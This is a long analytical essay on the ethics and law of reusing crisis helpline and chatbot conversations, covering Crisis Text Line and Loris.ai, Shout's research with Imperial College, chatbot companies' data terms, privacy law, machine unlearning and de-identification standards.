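Trujillo's reply to Reierson relies on four claims: texters and volunteers accept a policy that discloses research; Crisis Text Line never made money from identifiable information; Loris.ai accessed nothing after early 2020; and the helpline gained nothing financially. All four may well be accurate, but they address less of the criticism than they seem to.

The critics' complaint was about de-identified text, so a denial about identifiable information does not address it. Loris.ai's access ended in early 2020, but the company could use the conversations for about two years after the licence. The venture made no profit, but the board had hoped for dividends or a profitable sale of its stake, and would have had them if Loris.ai had done better.

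The board also had a chance to end the agreement earlier. After a change of leadership in 2020, it froze the sharing and put off deciding on the relationship until 2022, because boyd, then the board's chair, thought employees' concerns about the organisation should come first. By then the original motive had weakened considerably, as the helpline's revenue in 2020 was $49 million, about 19 times the 2017 figure.

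Trujillo writes that volunteers had always accepted the general privacy policy, and that a separate volunteer policy followed in 2021 for transparency. Reierson dates the first volunteer policy to October 2022, three months after he asked the legal department about volunteers' consent and received no answer. On either date, the separate policy came years after the academic programme and the licence.

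### The exchange in the journal

The *Journal of Medical Internet Research* took nearly three years to publish the argument. Its *Correction* (2024) added the undeclared ties between the Pisani paper's writers and Crisis Text Line. It also disclosed that two of them, the helpline's chief data scientist and its chief medical officer, had known about the Loris.ai licence when the paper was submitted. None of the 13 writers reported a financial stake in the company.

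The 2019 paper discusses spinning off a separate company to share data with researchers and states that Crisis Text Line decided against it. That company would have served academics, so the statement wasn't false, but readers would have wanted to know that a different spin-off, Loris.ai, had already held a licence to the transcripts for a year. Pisani, Gallo and colleagues write in *Authors' Reply* (2025) that no one on the data advisory board knew about Loris.ai. This can only be true of the outside experts, since the chief data scientist chaired the ethics committee.

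On consent, Pisani and colleagues concede in their reply that the terms could have been simpler. They rely mainly on review boards, which examine whether the consent process is adequate and whether vulnerable people have enough protection. But in the same passage they add that boards often decide that analysing data without identifying information is not research on human subjects. A board that decides this has no reason to examine the consent process, so the safeguard can be missing in the cases where Pisani and colleagues depend on it.

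It was also never meant for work inside the helpline. Trujillo writes that a review board has overseen Crisis Text Line's in-house research only since 2023, years after the organisation built the phrase-based model and the neural networks that sorted its queue. So academics who studied the conversations faced more outside scrutiny than the staff who trained classifiers on them.

Eysenbach, the journal's editor-in-chief, mostly sides with Pisani and colleagues in his editorial. He accepts that a link to terms of service isn't necessarily informed consent, but argues that organisations can usually reuse de-identified data without explicit consent, and that review boards should judge the risk. He treats the Loris.ai affair as a separate debate that doesn't undermine the academic guidelines. In his view, the helpline's main mistake was to rule out sharing data commercially and then assume that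 people who accepted research would also accept commercial sharing.

He also calls the ethics committee exemplary, which seems too generous. He says such a board must be independent, yet an employee chaired this one and the helpline's executives had the final say over its recommendations. The committee could judge only the proposals brought to it, and nobody brought it the most controversial one.

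### Shout and Imperial College London

Shout is a free text service that Mental Health Innovations, a British charity, launched publicly in 2019 with funding from the foundation of Prince William and his wife. In March 2020 Shout's website assured users that "individual conversations cannot and will not ever be shared", but that sentence was gone by late 2021, according to the New Daily's *Royals’ mental health helpline exposed user conversations* (2022), which followed a report by the Guardian.

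In December 2021 a team from Imperial College London and the charity had published the research that made the missing promise newsworthy. *Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale* (Liu, Peach and colleagues, 2021) used 271,445 Shout conversations, which contained 10,809,178 messages, about 40 each. The conversations took place between February 2018 and April 2020, so some people were texting while the promise was on the website. The study's approval number begins with 19, which suggests that Imperial's ethics committee approved it in 2019. If so, the promise was still on the website after the study was approved.

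The charity removed names, phone numbers, addresses and other identifiers by comparing the text with a list of words, and the researchers could read the conversations only on a secure server. They kept about two-thirds of the conversations, dropping the shortest and longest. They adapted a language model to the way texters and volunteers write by hiding random words and training it to fill them in. Finally, they trained it to predict what stage a conversation had reached, the purpose of each message (such as expressing distress), and who the texter was.

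This last task raises a consent problem that the news coverage missed. After each conversation, Shout invites texters to fill in an optional survey about themselves, and only about 14% of the conversations had a completed survey. The researchers used those answers to train models that estimated whether the other texters were 13 or under, autistic or non-binary. Their purpose was reasonable, to find out whom the service reached, and they reported only totals. But most of these texters had not answered the questions, and some had presumably chosen not to.

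A rough estimate from the models is that 4.35% of texters were aged 13 or under. That would mean between 8,000 and 12,000 conversations, depending on whether the estimate covers the filtered set or all conversations. According to the paper's ethics statement, national law and the institution's rules did not require written consent from a parent or guardian.

After the story broke, Shout (2022) published a statement saying that it sometimes shares anonymised data with carefully selected academics and that "as such, researchers cannot access complete conversations." This is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues, who list classifying full conversations as one of their three tasks. Perhaps the charity meant that a conversation is no longer complete once names and addresses are removed, though few people who had read the original promise would have understood it that way.

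The New Daily also reported that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, was looking into whether Shout had mishandled the data. According to Shout's privacy notice, updated in June 2026, the charity relied solely on consent until 6 November 2023 and now relies mostly on other legal grounds, such as its legitimate interest in running and improving the service. This is more honest in one way, because the charity no longer treats a text message with a link as agreement, but it also means that a texter's agreement no longer matters much. The notice also discloses that an AI program that plays a texter, so that volunteers can practise, was trained on anonymised conversations.

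### Reasons for using the text anyway

The best argument for reusing conversations is that it helps the next person who texts. According to boyd, it would have been unethical not to use past conversations to train counsellors, and she came to the same view about using them to sort the queue. The model trained on Crisis Text Line's records sorted the queue better than the staff's word list had, which supports her view. Anyone who texts today benefits from what earlier texters wrote, so it seems fair for their own words to help someone later.

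This argument supports reusing the conversations inside the helpline much better than it supports using them to build customer-service software. A duty to learn from the conversations justifies skipping consent only if asking for it would make the learning impossible or much worse, and boyd doesn't show that it would.

People can object to how others use their words even when nobody can tell who wrote them. Someone who texted about being abused might not want a company to use the exchange to soothe angry customers. This weakens the argument that reusing de-identified text does no harm. How well de-identification works is a separate problem, and boyd herself accepted that re-identification might be possible even after scrubbing, which is why the researchers' contracts prohibited it.

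Eysenbach reports a 2024 proposal that partly addresses this concern. Under the proposal, removing identifiers from digital mental health data would no longer be enough to waive consent. Researchers would also have to produce socially valuable knowledge, share its benefits and burdens fairly, be open about how they use the data, let people withdraw, give those affected a say in the research, and report the results responsibly. Shout's study would do fairly well on social value, but the sentence on Shout's website would count heavily against the study on openness.

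The reuse of crisis conversations would be better judged by how close the new use is to the reason the person wrote than by whether it is commercial. A chatbot company that trains a crisis classifier on its own users' conversations is a commercial user, but it is using the text to protect the same kind of people who wrote it. Loris.ai, also a commercial user, was using crisis conversations to help businesses talk to their customers. Many people would still draw the line at commercial use, and Eysenbach cites research showing that people generally distrust technology and drug companies with their data more than they distrust researchers. That distinction is useful as a reason to scrutinize for-profit uses more closely.

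The broken promises are the easiest part of both cases to judge, because both helplines chose to write "never". The promises mattered even though most texters probably hadn't read them or the terms. Schools, doctors and journalists who recommend a helpline may well check its privacy page, and they can't do their job if that page is unreliable. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line’s Data Sharing* asks readers whether they would keep texting after a reply telling them that the conversation will help a for-profit subsidiary build a customer-support tool. If an organisation would be afraid to send that message, it has good reason to doubt that people have agreed to this use of their conversations.

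The greatest fear is that such stories will put people off asking for help. Shout's figures are somewhat reassuring. It had completed more than 900,000 conversations by the time of the Imperial study and nearly 2.5 million by April 2024, according to Imperial College London's *Help is just a text away*. Conversations were accumulating much faster than before the controversy. But demand was rising anyway, many texters may never have heard the story, and the figures can't include anyone who decided not to text.

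### Asking later, or asking separately

A helpline could ask for permission after the crisis, when the person is calmer and can refuse without losing anything. Shout's survey gives a rough idea of how many might reply. If 14% of people agreed, a collection the size of the Imperial one would still contain about 37,000 conversations, several times as many as the SafeUT or Sahar researchers had for their risk models. So a large helpline could ask for permission and may still have enough conversations to learn from.

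But it might make it worse, because the people who reply are not typical. Among Shout's survey respondents, 6.18% reported an autism diagnosis, against an estimated 1.28% of all texters, and 4.94% were non-binary, against an estimated 1.60%. Liu and colleagues describe both groups as five times over-represented, but their own figures give about three times for non-binary texters. The estimates for all texters come from the models, so they are uncertain too.

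The bigger problem for a crisis classifier is that the missing conversations would probably include those most needed to train it. A texter who was taken away by ambulance, or who is furious that the counsellor called the police, seems unlikely to fill in a form the next day, and someone who died can't. Sahar had only 312 imminent-risk chats in about five years. At a 14% response rate, about 43 would remain, even if people in the greatest danger replied as often as everyone else.

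Asking for consent in a later message is also risky. Shout tells people they might want to delete their conversations from their phones, presumably because someone else could read them. A parent or an abusive partner might see a text sent a week later asking for permission to reuse a conversation about suicide. Asking at the end of the conversation would be safer, although some people will still be in a bad state then.

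Opt-in donation would separate the request for consent from the help. Someone could talk to a counsellor first and then choose whether to donate the conversation, having been told clearly that refusing changes nothing. Anthropic's test of its chatbot loosely followed this idea by using conversations that users had shared through a feedback button, though a person who presses the button to complain about a bad answer may not be thinking about testing or training. A helpline could also ask separately for permission to use conversations to manage its own queue, to share them with university researchers and to share them with companies. That would have exposed the problem with Loris.ai at once, because Crisis Text Line would have had to explain the company's purpose to texters when asking for their conversations.

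In 2022, Crisis Text Line promised to test new ways for texters to consent that would not create barriers to reaching a counsellor. Three years later, Trujillo was still describing a link to terms that texters had to accept, with a clearer summary at the top, and a right to delete their conversations. Deletion gives texters some control, but it is a weak substitute for a choice because they have to know the option exists and act on it, and may have to give up the record of the conversation to keep it out of research.

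If a helpline decides that it needs the conversations of people who never answer a request for consent, it can at least consult others who have been in their position. Shout and Imperial worked with a nine-person Service User Voice Group on a 2024 report about how people reach the service, which used data from more than 2.5 million conversations. The group couldn't consent on behalf of everyone else, but people who have used a helpline can notice things that specialists overlook, such as how the word "anonymised" sounds to someone who has just described being assaulted. Crisis Text Line's committee consisted of academics and technology experts, and no seat was reserved for a texter.

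Such a panel would need more power than that committee had. It would have to review every proposed use of the data, including commercial deals and models built in-house, and be able to stop any of them. The executive who wants the data should not control who sits on it. A panel that could only comment on finished plans would probably have improved the wording of Crisis Text Line's terms but left the licence unchanged.

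Surveys could show whether a panel's views are widely shared. The arguments in the journal cite no survey of crisis-line users' views on the reuse of their conversations. Trujillo cites texters' answers about access to professional mental health support, and Eysenbach mentions research on commercial distrust, but that research concerns data sharing in general. A useful survey would describe specific uses, because a person may be glad for their conversation to help prioritize later texters but appalled if it helps train a sales tool. It would also have to reach people who stopped using the service, which a questionnaire sent at the end of each conversation can't do.

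## What chatbot terms and privacy law allow

Like the helplines, chatbot companies rely on a link to terms that few people read. The terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Character.AI let the companies do a great deal with users' conversations, but privacy law, at least in Europe and a few American states, may not permit all of it.

### What the companies allow themselves

Since October 2025 Anthropic has trained Claude on consumers' conversations unless they opt out. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reported that users previously had to opt in. Opting out doesn't exempt conversations that Anthropic's systems flag for safety review. Under the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic may use these conversations for "model improvement" in order to detect harmful content, enforce its policies or advance AI safety research, according to a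 copy of the changes on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* adds that this includes training models for its Safeguards team, which is responsible for how Claude handles conversations about suicide.

The exception used to be narrower. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that Anthropic could use flagged text to improve its abuse detection but not its models. The current wording doesn't clearly exclude training Claude on this text, since "AI safety research" could include that.

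It isn't clear that a crisis flag triggers the exception. Someone who tells Claude they want to die hasn't broken any rule, and Anthropic says the crisis classifier is used to show a banner. It has not explained whether a banner also counts as a flag for safety review. Until July, Anthropic's promise to separate flagged text from the user's ID before training safety models covered only possible violations of its usage policy. The promise now also covers text flagged for "harmful content", a phrase that could more easily include a suicidal disclosure.

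The same gap appears in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which gives these periods, subject to exceptions for legal duties, disputes and policy violations:

| What happened to the conversation | How long Anthropic may keep it |
|---|---|
| The user deleted it | Up to 30 days |
| The user allowed training | Up to 5 years, de-identified |
| The user sent it as feedback | 5 years |
| A system flagged it as breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years, and the classifier's scores for up to 7 |
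| The crisis classifier flagged it | No period given |

If the seven-year rule also applied to crisis scores, Anthropic would delete what someone wrote but keep a record for years afterward that they had probably been suicidal. Separating flagged text from a user's ID also doesn't make the text anonymous, because Anthropic reserves the right to reconnect the two to enforce its terms.

Feedback is a second exception to the opt-out. When a user presses thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic may store the whole conversation, separate it from the user's ID and use it for research or training. This is how Anthropic obtained the real crisis conversations for its tests of Claude. Axios found that when people give feedback, a dialog box tells them about the possible training. That is much better than a link to terms, because users see the notice while deciding whether to share and lose nothing by refusing.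 Still, one click shares the whole conversation, which may include a disclosure the user made an hour before the answer they are rating.

OpenAI's opt-out looks stronger, but a user who opts out still can't be sure that their words will never train a safety classifier. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises not to train its models on new conversations after a user opts out, and the only exception it mentions is feedback. OpenAI also offers developers a moderation model that scores text for an intention to self-harm, among other things. According to *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model's training data included "de-identified real-world data", and OpenAI trained and tested the model on production data. The document doesn't specify whether OpenAI excluded data from people who had opted out. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*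 (2026) also lets the company use de-identified data to improve its services, without tying that permission to the opt-out.

OpenAI deletes chats that users have cleared within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or has to keep them for security or legal reasons. It states no time limit for those exceptions. Even a temporary chat, which someone in distress might choose for privacy, can stay on OpenAI's systems for 30 days for safety purposes.

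Authorised OpenAI staff and contractors may read conversations to investigate abuse or security incidents, help users who contact them, fix product problems, handle legal matters, or improve models if the user hasn't opted out. That list doesn't include checking whether a user is safe, although Trusted Contact's reviewers do this. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes reviewers looking at the surrounding conversation and at patterns in the user's behaviour over time, so one flagged message can lead a stranger to read much more of what the user wrote. Anthropic's policy lets it share conversations with service providers that investigate safety issues, and with authorities or others if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm.

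Character.AI, whose users talk to simulated characters, has the most permissive terms. A clause quoted by ConductAtlas lets the company use people's information to train its models and develop new ones. BAA Atlas' *Does Character.AI train on your data?* reports that only users in the UK and the European Economic Area can opt out, and only from training generative AI. The opt-out might not cover a classifier that outputs a score instead of text. According to ConductAtlas, Character.AI also asks users not to share sensitive personal information, but because people confide in its characters, this request protects the company more than the user.

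*User Privacy and Large Language Models* examined six leading developers' policies and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default and that some kept the data indefinitely.

### Is a message about suicide health data?

HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, usually does not protect conversations with chatbots or free helplines. It covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle data for them. A chatbot company normally has none of these roles when it talks to a consumer, and neither does a free helpline that bills no insurer. A statement that would be strongly protected in a therapist's notes can therefore have no HIPAA protection in a chat log.

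Some states have tried to fill the gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most organisations since March 2024, covers information that identifies a person's past, present or future mental health, expressly including conclusions that an algorithm draws from other information. A crisis score attached to someone's account seems to fit that definition easily. Hanson reads the Washington law this way, and Connecticut's privacy act too, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

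The Washington law also applies to nonprofits. An organisation needs consent to collect health data for a specified purpose, unless the collection is necessary for a service the person requested. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. A helpline can argue that it needs a texter's words to reply, but it would struggle to show that training a future model is necessary for the service the texter requested.

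Anthropic has a separate policy for states with such laws, but its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes that policy as applying to people who connect outside health apps to Claude. Someone who types that they want to die has revealed far more about their health than someone who uploads a step count, and the Washington law does not distinguish between data that comes from an app and data that doesn't.

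OpenAI, by contrast, added a statement in May 2026 that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users, according to ConductAtlas. The wording echoes California's privacy law, which gives people a right to limit some uses of sensitive data but exempts companies that don't draw such inferences. A classifier that estimates whether a user intends to harm themselves seems to infer a characteristic. OpenAI could answer that it is assessing a conversation and not a person, but that answer is less convincing because its safety summaries carry signs of risk from one conversation to the next.

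European law is clearer. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has kept in similar form, restricts the use of sensitive data, including data that reveals someone's mental health. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that this includes information that has to be inferred. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the protection applies even if the information is wrong or the company wasn't looking for it. So if a classifier mistakes a novelist for a person in crisis and the company records the flag against the account, that record may also be health data.

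### What permits reuse without consent

A company that uses health data in Europe needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and a specific exception under Article 9. Companies that train on chats usually rely on "legitimate interests", a basis that applies when a company's reasons for using the data outweigh the effect on users. This can satisfy Article 6, but it isn't one of the exceptions in Article 9. OpenAI's table of legal bases gives legitimate interests as the ground for training models and lists no Article 9 exception for health data.

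The exceptions fit crisis classifiers badly. One permits the use of health data to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. It applies much more clearly to someone who is unconscious than to someone still using the chatbot, and it hardly applies to training a classifier months later. OpenAI cites the related Article 6 basis, vital interests, for alerting parents about a teenager in danger. That use is sensible, but it leaves open whether Article 9 permits the use of health data.

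Article 9's exception for scientific research is more promising. It applies where EU or national law provides for the work and there are safeguards for the people concerned. Anthropic already relied on consent and legitimate interests as its grounds for improving models, and in July 2026 it added scientific research. A university study of which callers a helpline misses would probably qualify. A company that retrains a commercial classifier every few months would find it harder to qualify, even if the classifier does some good.

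Shout relies on a UK rule for confidential advice and support, which can apply when asking for consent would interfere with the service. The rule fits counselling well, and arguably also fits sorting the queue, which Shout does with technology from Crisis Text Line. But Shout lists anonymising conversations for research as a separate purpose, for which it cites only its legitimate interests. Removing someone's name from a message about suicide is itself a use of health data, so Shout presumably needs a second ground for that step too. It could argue that research is part of providing the service, but this argument is weaker when the anonymised text goes to outside partners.

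In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Article 9 exception for developing AI. It was meant for developers who try to keep sensitive data out of their training sets but can't remove every trace. Developers of a crisis classifier would include such data deliberately, so even this exception would suit them poorly.

In US states without health-data laws, a company can mostly do what its terms allow as long as it doesn't mislead people. The exact wording of an opt-out therefore matters more there than in Europe.

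### When a trained model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so whether it covers a model trained on crisis conversations depends largely on whether the model still contains personal data. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says that the company's models don't store text the way a database does. Hamburg's data protection authority went further in 2024 and argued that a language model contains no personal data at all, because it stores only numerical relations between fragments of words.

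The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, did not accept that as a general rule. Its Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, looks at what someone could get out of a model and pays much less attention to how the model stores it. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two probabilities are both insignificant:

1. that someone could extract training data about an individual directly from the model;
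2. that someone could obtain such data, deliberately or by accident, by querying it.

Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and the developer should keep records of its tests. A classifier that returns a single score has fewer ways to leak text than a chatbot, but it doesn't pass automatically, because even showing that someone's conversation was in a suicide dataset would reveal something very sensitive.

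The opinion also covers models trained unlawfully. If the company can show that the finished model is anonymous, the Board considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to its later use, so the earlier violation needn't stop the company from using it. This seems too generous to a company that ignored people's objections, although regulators can still punish the original violation. The Board didn't analyze Article 9, so the opinion doesn't settle when a company may train on health data.

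In September 2025 the Court of Justice made the test for personal data depend more on who holds the data. It ruled that text stripped of identifiers may be personal data for an organisation that can reconnect it to people, but not for a recipient with no reasonable way to do so. The ruling might help a university that receives a helpline's scrubbed transcripts, but it would not help a company that keeps the means to reconnect flagged chats to their users.

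### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has several times made companies destroy models as well as data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had kept the pictures of people who deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app had collected from children under 13 without their parents' permission. In 2023 the FTC required the home-camera maker Ring to delete models derived from private videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully.

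A crisis classifier trained on conversations that a company had promised not to use would resemble these cases. The threat of deletion is strong because it would take away the advantage the company gained from the data, which may be worth more than a fine. But all three cases ended in settlements, so they don't show how far a court would let the FTC go if a company fought it. Deleting a working crisis classifier could also leave people in danger unflagged until the company built a replacement, so a regulator might reasonably give the company time to retrain on lawful data first.

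The FTC's authority also largely excludes genuine nonprofits. It could have investigated Loris.ai for using crisis conversations far more easily than it could have investigated Crisis Text Line, the nonprofit that supplied them. European regulators' authority covers nonprofits too. According to the Board's opinion, these regulators can order a developer to erase an unlawfully trained model if milder measures are not enough.

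### The duty to detect and the duty to collect little

Privacy law pushes companies to keep less data, but newer laws require them to notice when a user is suicidal. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

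From 1 July 2027, operators must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must include how many crisis referrals the chatbot made in the previous calendar year and how the operator detects and responds to suicidal ideation. It must not contain personal information. Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", a phrase the law doesn't define.

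New York's law on AI companions took effect slightly earlier, in November 2025, and also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal ideation. By Hanson's count, nearly a dozen states now have such laws. Users can sue under the laws in California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington. Oregon's SB 1546 extends detection to a user's intent to self-harm, and Connecticut's SB 5 requires responses based on "clinical best practices and expertise".

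Hanson doubts that anyone can meet an evidence-based standard with confidence, because no widely validated method predicts suicidal intent at scale outside clinical settings. Language models do reasonably well when someone states an intention openly but are less reliable with passive ideation. In one test, a person mentioned wondering about death lately without thinking about how or when, and the model responded as if this were a philosophical remark and offered no crisis resources.

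The referral count that SB 243 requires won't show how many users in crisis a classifier misses, because it measures only how often the operator made a referral. A company could double the count by lowering its classifier's threshold, and a low count could mean either that few users were in crisis or that the classifier missed most of them. To interpret the count, the state would need estimates of the classifier's recall and precision, which SB 243 doesn't explicitly require.

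According to Hanson, operators have to analyse and retain sensitive data to detect risk, but the principle of data minimisation calls for collecting no more than they need, and several state privacy laws restrict what they may do with health data. Washington has both kinds of law. Its health-data law has exceptions for dealing with fraud, harassment and illegal acts, but none written for protecting a user from suicide. Vermont's H 814 adds a right to revoke consent to the use of sensitive data, and Hanson worries that the people who revoke consent will be the ones a classifier most needs to learn from.

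The conflict is real, but narrower than this suggests. An operator can scan a message, show a banner, add one to a counter and keep nothing else. SB 243's reporting duty requires little more than that counter. Training the classifier and checking its mistakes do require stored conversations, but the law doesn't specify how many or whose. An operator could meet a sensible evidence standard with simulated conversations and a modest sample that people had agreed to donate. It would be hard to justify keeping every flagged chat for years by citing the duty to detect.

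Lawmakers could make this easier by letting operators use crisis data to test detectors and forbidding them to use it for advertising or general model training. Hanson suggests that lawmakers clarify "safe harbors", conditions under which an operator trying to protect both safety and privacy would know it was following the law.

### Children and teenagers

The main age threshold in American law is 13. A commercial service needs a parent's permission to collect personal data from a younger child, and under a 2025 revision of the federal rules, it generally needs separate permission to give the data to another company for training AI. OpenAI's policy is not to knowingly collect data from children under 13. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the parent can control whether OpenAI trains its models on the teenager's conversations, even when those conversations are about the parent.

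Under the GDPR, an online service that relies on a child's consent normally needs a parent's agreement if the child is below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. But under one of the regulation's recitals, this shouldn't be necessary for counselling offered directly to a child. A child who is afraid of a parent can't ask that parent's permission to get help. The recital supports counselling without a parent's agreement, but it doesn't follow that a helpline can also train a model on the conversation without it.

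SB 243 has extra rules for users the operator knows are minors. For example, the operator must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Some companies exclude minors instead. Anthropic requires users to be 18 and disables accounts it confirms belong to children, and Character.AI closed open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. This reduces the amount of children's text in the training data, but teenagers who lie about their age will still use the service, and a crisis classifier trained almost entirely on adults may miss signs of crisis in these teenagers. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* found, however, that four of the six developers it examined appeared to include children's chats in training.

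### Taking the words back

Crisis Text Line's command for deleting a conversation is DELETE. Shout's is LOOFAH, which a texter has to send and then confirm. Shout then erases the texter's personal information, unless it has to keep some, for example to protect a child. Without the command, Shout keeps phone numbers and messages for up to seven years after the texter's last contact. STOP is easier to guess, but it only ends the messages.

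Shout keeps anonymised data from conversations indefinitely, so the timing of a deletion request matters. Sending LOOFAH before Shout makes the anonymised copy should keep a texter's words out of it, but sending it a year later may erase only the original, since Shout treats the copy as no longer about anyone. Crisis Text Line also keeps de-identified data indefinitely, so its texters face much the same problem.

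Deleting a chat or turning off training doesn't change a model that has already learned from the conversation. Anthropic says that if a user does either, it won't use the chat for future training, but the chat will remain in training runs already in progress and in finished models.

Removing one person's data from a simple model would be easy. Suppose a phrase appears in 40 of 1,000 high-risk conversations and in 100 of 10,000 conversations overall. The ratio behind Crisis Text Line's phrase scores would be 4% divided by 1%, or 4. If one of the 40 texters asks for deletion, the helpline can subtract their conversation from each count, and the ratio falls to 3.94, exactly what it would have been if the person had never written.

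A neural network has no such counts. During training, the developer repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical settings, θ, to reduce its error *L* on one example or a small batch:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇*L*(θₖ; *x*ₖ)

Here *x*ₖ is the text used at step *k*, ∇*L* is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is the size of the adjustment. Every later step starts from settings that *x*ₖ has already changed. Subtracting the adjustment made at step *k* therefore wouldn't remove all of the text's influence, because every later adjustment would have been slightly different without it.

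Retraining from scratch without the deleted text is the sure way to remove its influence, but while this is affordable for a small classifier, it is very expensive for a large language model. Machine unlearning is the search for cheaper methods. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed splitting the data into separate parts, training a model on each and combining their predictions. When someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the model that learned from their data. This method suits rare crises poorly because each model has few examples to learn from. If Sahar split its 312 imminent-risk chats among 20 models, each would learn from about 16.

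Other methods adjust the finished network so that it behaves as if it had forgotten. These methods are faster, but it is hard to prove that they worked. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) that some language models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. When the researchers stored the models' numbers less precisely, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%, because the information had mostly been hidden rather than removed.

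Scheduled retraining is probably the best practical way to handle deletion requests for a crisis classifier. Developers need to retrain anyway as people's language changes, and they can leave out every conversation deleted since the last version. They have to be able to match each deletion request to its training text, so the text can't be fully anonymous while they hold it. They also have to retire the old model and tell users roughly how long that will take.

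## Removing identities from conversations and how they are recovered

Most people who write to a helpline or a chatbot in a crisis will probably never ask to have their conversations withdrawn. Their main protection is de-identification before developers or researchers use the text. This usually stops a casual reader from learning who wrote a conversation. It protects much less against a language model that can search the web, and even less against a relative who already knows what happened.

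### Finding and replacing the names

De-identification starts with a program that looks for identifiers. Phone numbers and email addresses follow patterns, so simple rules catch most of them. Names are harder to catch, and a word list like Shout's can miss nicknames and misspellings. If the list includes the names Hope and Joy, the program may also remove words that a crisis classifier needs.

The alternative is to train a model to recognise names from their context, but such a model can fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of writing. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites one, trained on a standard set of medical records, that found only 39% of the names in a separate set of nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%. People who text a helpline often skip capital letters and misspell names, so a helpline has to test a tool built for hospitals on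 its own conversations before relying on it.

Large language models seem to do better. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) cites a test on 250 clinical letters in which locally run models removed about 99.2% of the identifiers. At that rate, if each of Kids Help Phone's roughly 700,000 conversations contained three identifiers, about 17,000 identifiers would still remain.

After the program finds an identifier, the developer has to decide whether to remove or replace it. *Barriers to sharing qualitative interview data and suggestions to overcome them*, a review of research on interview transcripts, describes three options: remove the detail, replace it with a broader category, or replace it with a fictional detail. Crisis Text Line used the first two.

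Replacing an identifying detail with a label can keep some of its meaning. *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks* (2025) replaced identifying details in transcripts of 77 therapy sessions with labels such as HUSBAND and HOMETOWN. These labels help a classifier because a husband leaving means something different from a colleague leaving. If a program replaces real names with invented ones instead, a reader can't easily tell a name it missed from the fake ones, but the helpline's own staff will also find the mistake harder to spot.

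The last step is to restrict who can read the result, as Crisis Text Line did by giving academic teams access to its locked-down remote machines for up to a year. Lifeline Australia kept even closer control of the 6,618 online chats analysed in *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia’s Online Chat Service* (Mazzer, Curll and colleagues, 2025). The researchers worked in a secure environment that Lifeline owned and managed. They received the date of each chat and the time of each message, but no names, phone numbers or email addresses.

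### Two standards from American health law

HIPAA usually doesn't cover free helplines, but its two de-identification standards are a useful benchmark. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains both in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012).

The first standard, Safe Harbor, is a list of 18 types of identifier that an organisation must remove. They include:

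- names, phone numbers, email addresses and account numbers;
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in that area;
- every part of a date except the year, if the date relates directly to the person;
- exact ages over 89;
- any other unique number, characteristic or code.

The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify the person. Lifeline's data would fail this standard because of the dates, although Lifeline is an Australian service and does not have to meet it.

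The rules on dates and places make people much harder to identify. HHS cites estimates that the combination of date of birth, gender and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of US residents. Replacing the date of birth with the year and the ZIP code with its first three digits lowers the estimated share to about 0.04%.

The final item on the list is the hardest to apply to a conversation. HHS gives the example of a patient whose record lists their occupation as the current president of a state university. A program that finds every phone number can still miss this kind of detail. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* similarly notes that the name of a specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date of treatment can together identify a child with cancer, even after a program has removed all the usual identifiers.

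Under the second standard, Expert Determination, a qualified person judges whether there is only a "very small" risk that the expected recipient could identify someone, and documents the analysis. HHS sets no numerical threshold for "very small". It says the risk depends on who will receive the data and what other information they can find, and that some experts put an expiry date on their judgement because technology changes.

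European and Canadian regulators recommend a threshold of 0.09, roughly a 1 in 11 chance, for the risk of re-identifying someone from a clinical trial report. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* describes how experts check a report against this threshold. They estimate the recall of the program that looked for identifiers, and *k*, the number of people who match each person's remaining details. If *k* people match equally well, a guess has a 1/*k* chance of being right. The experts combine the two estimates, and if the risk could plausibly exceed 0.09, they remove or blur more details.

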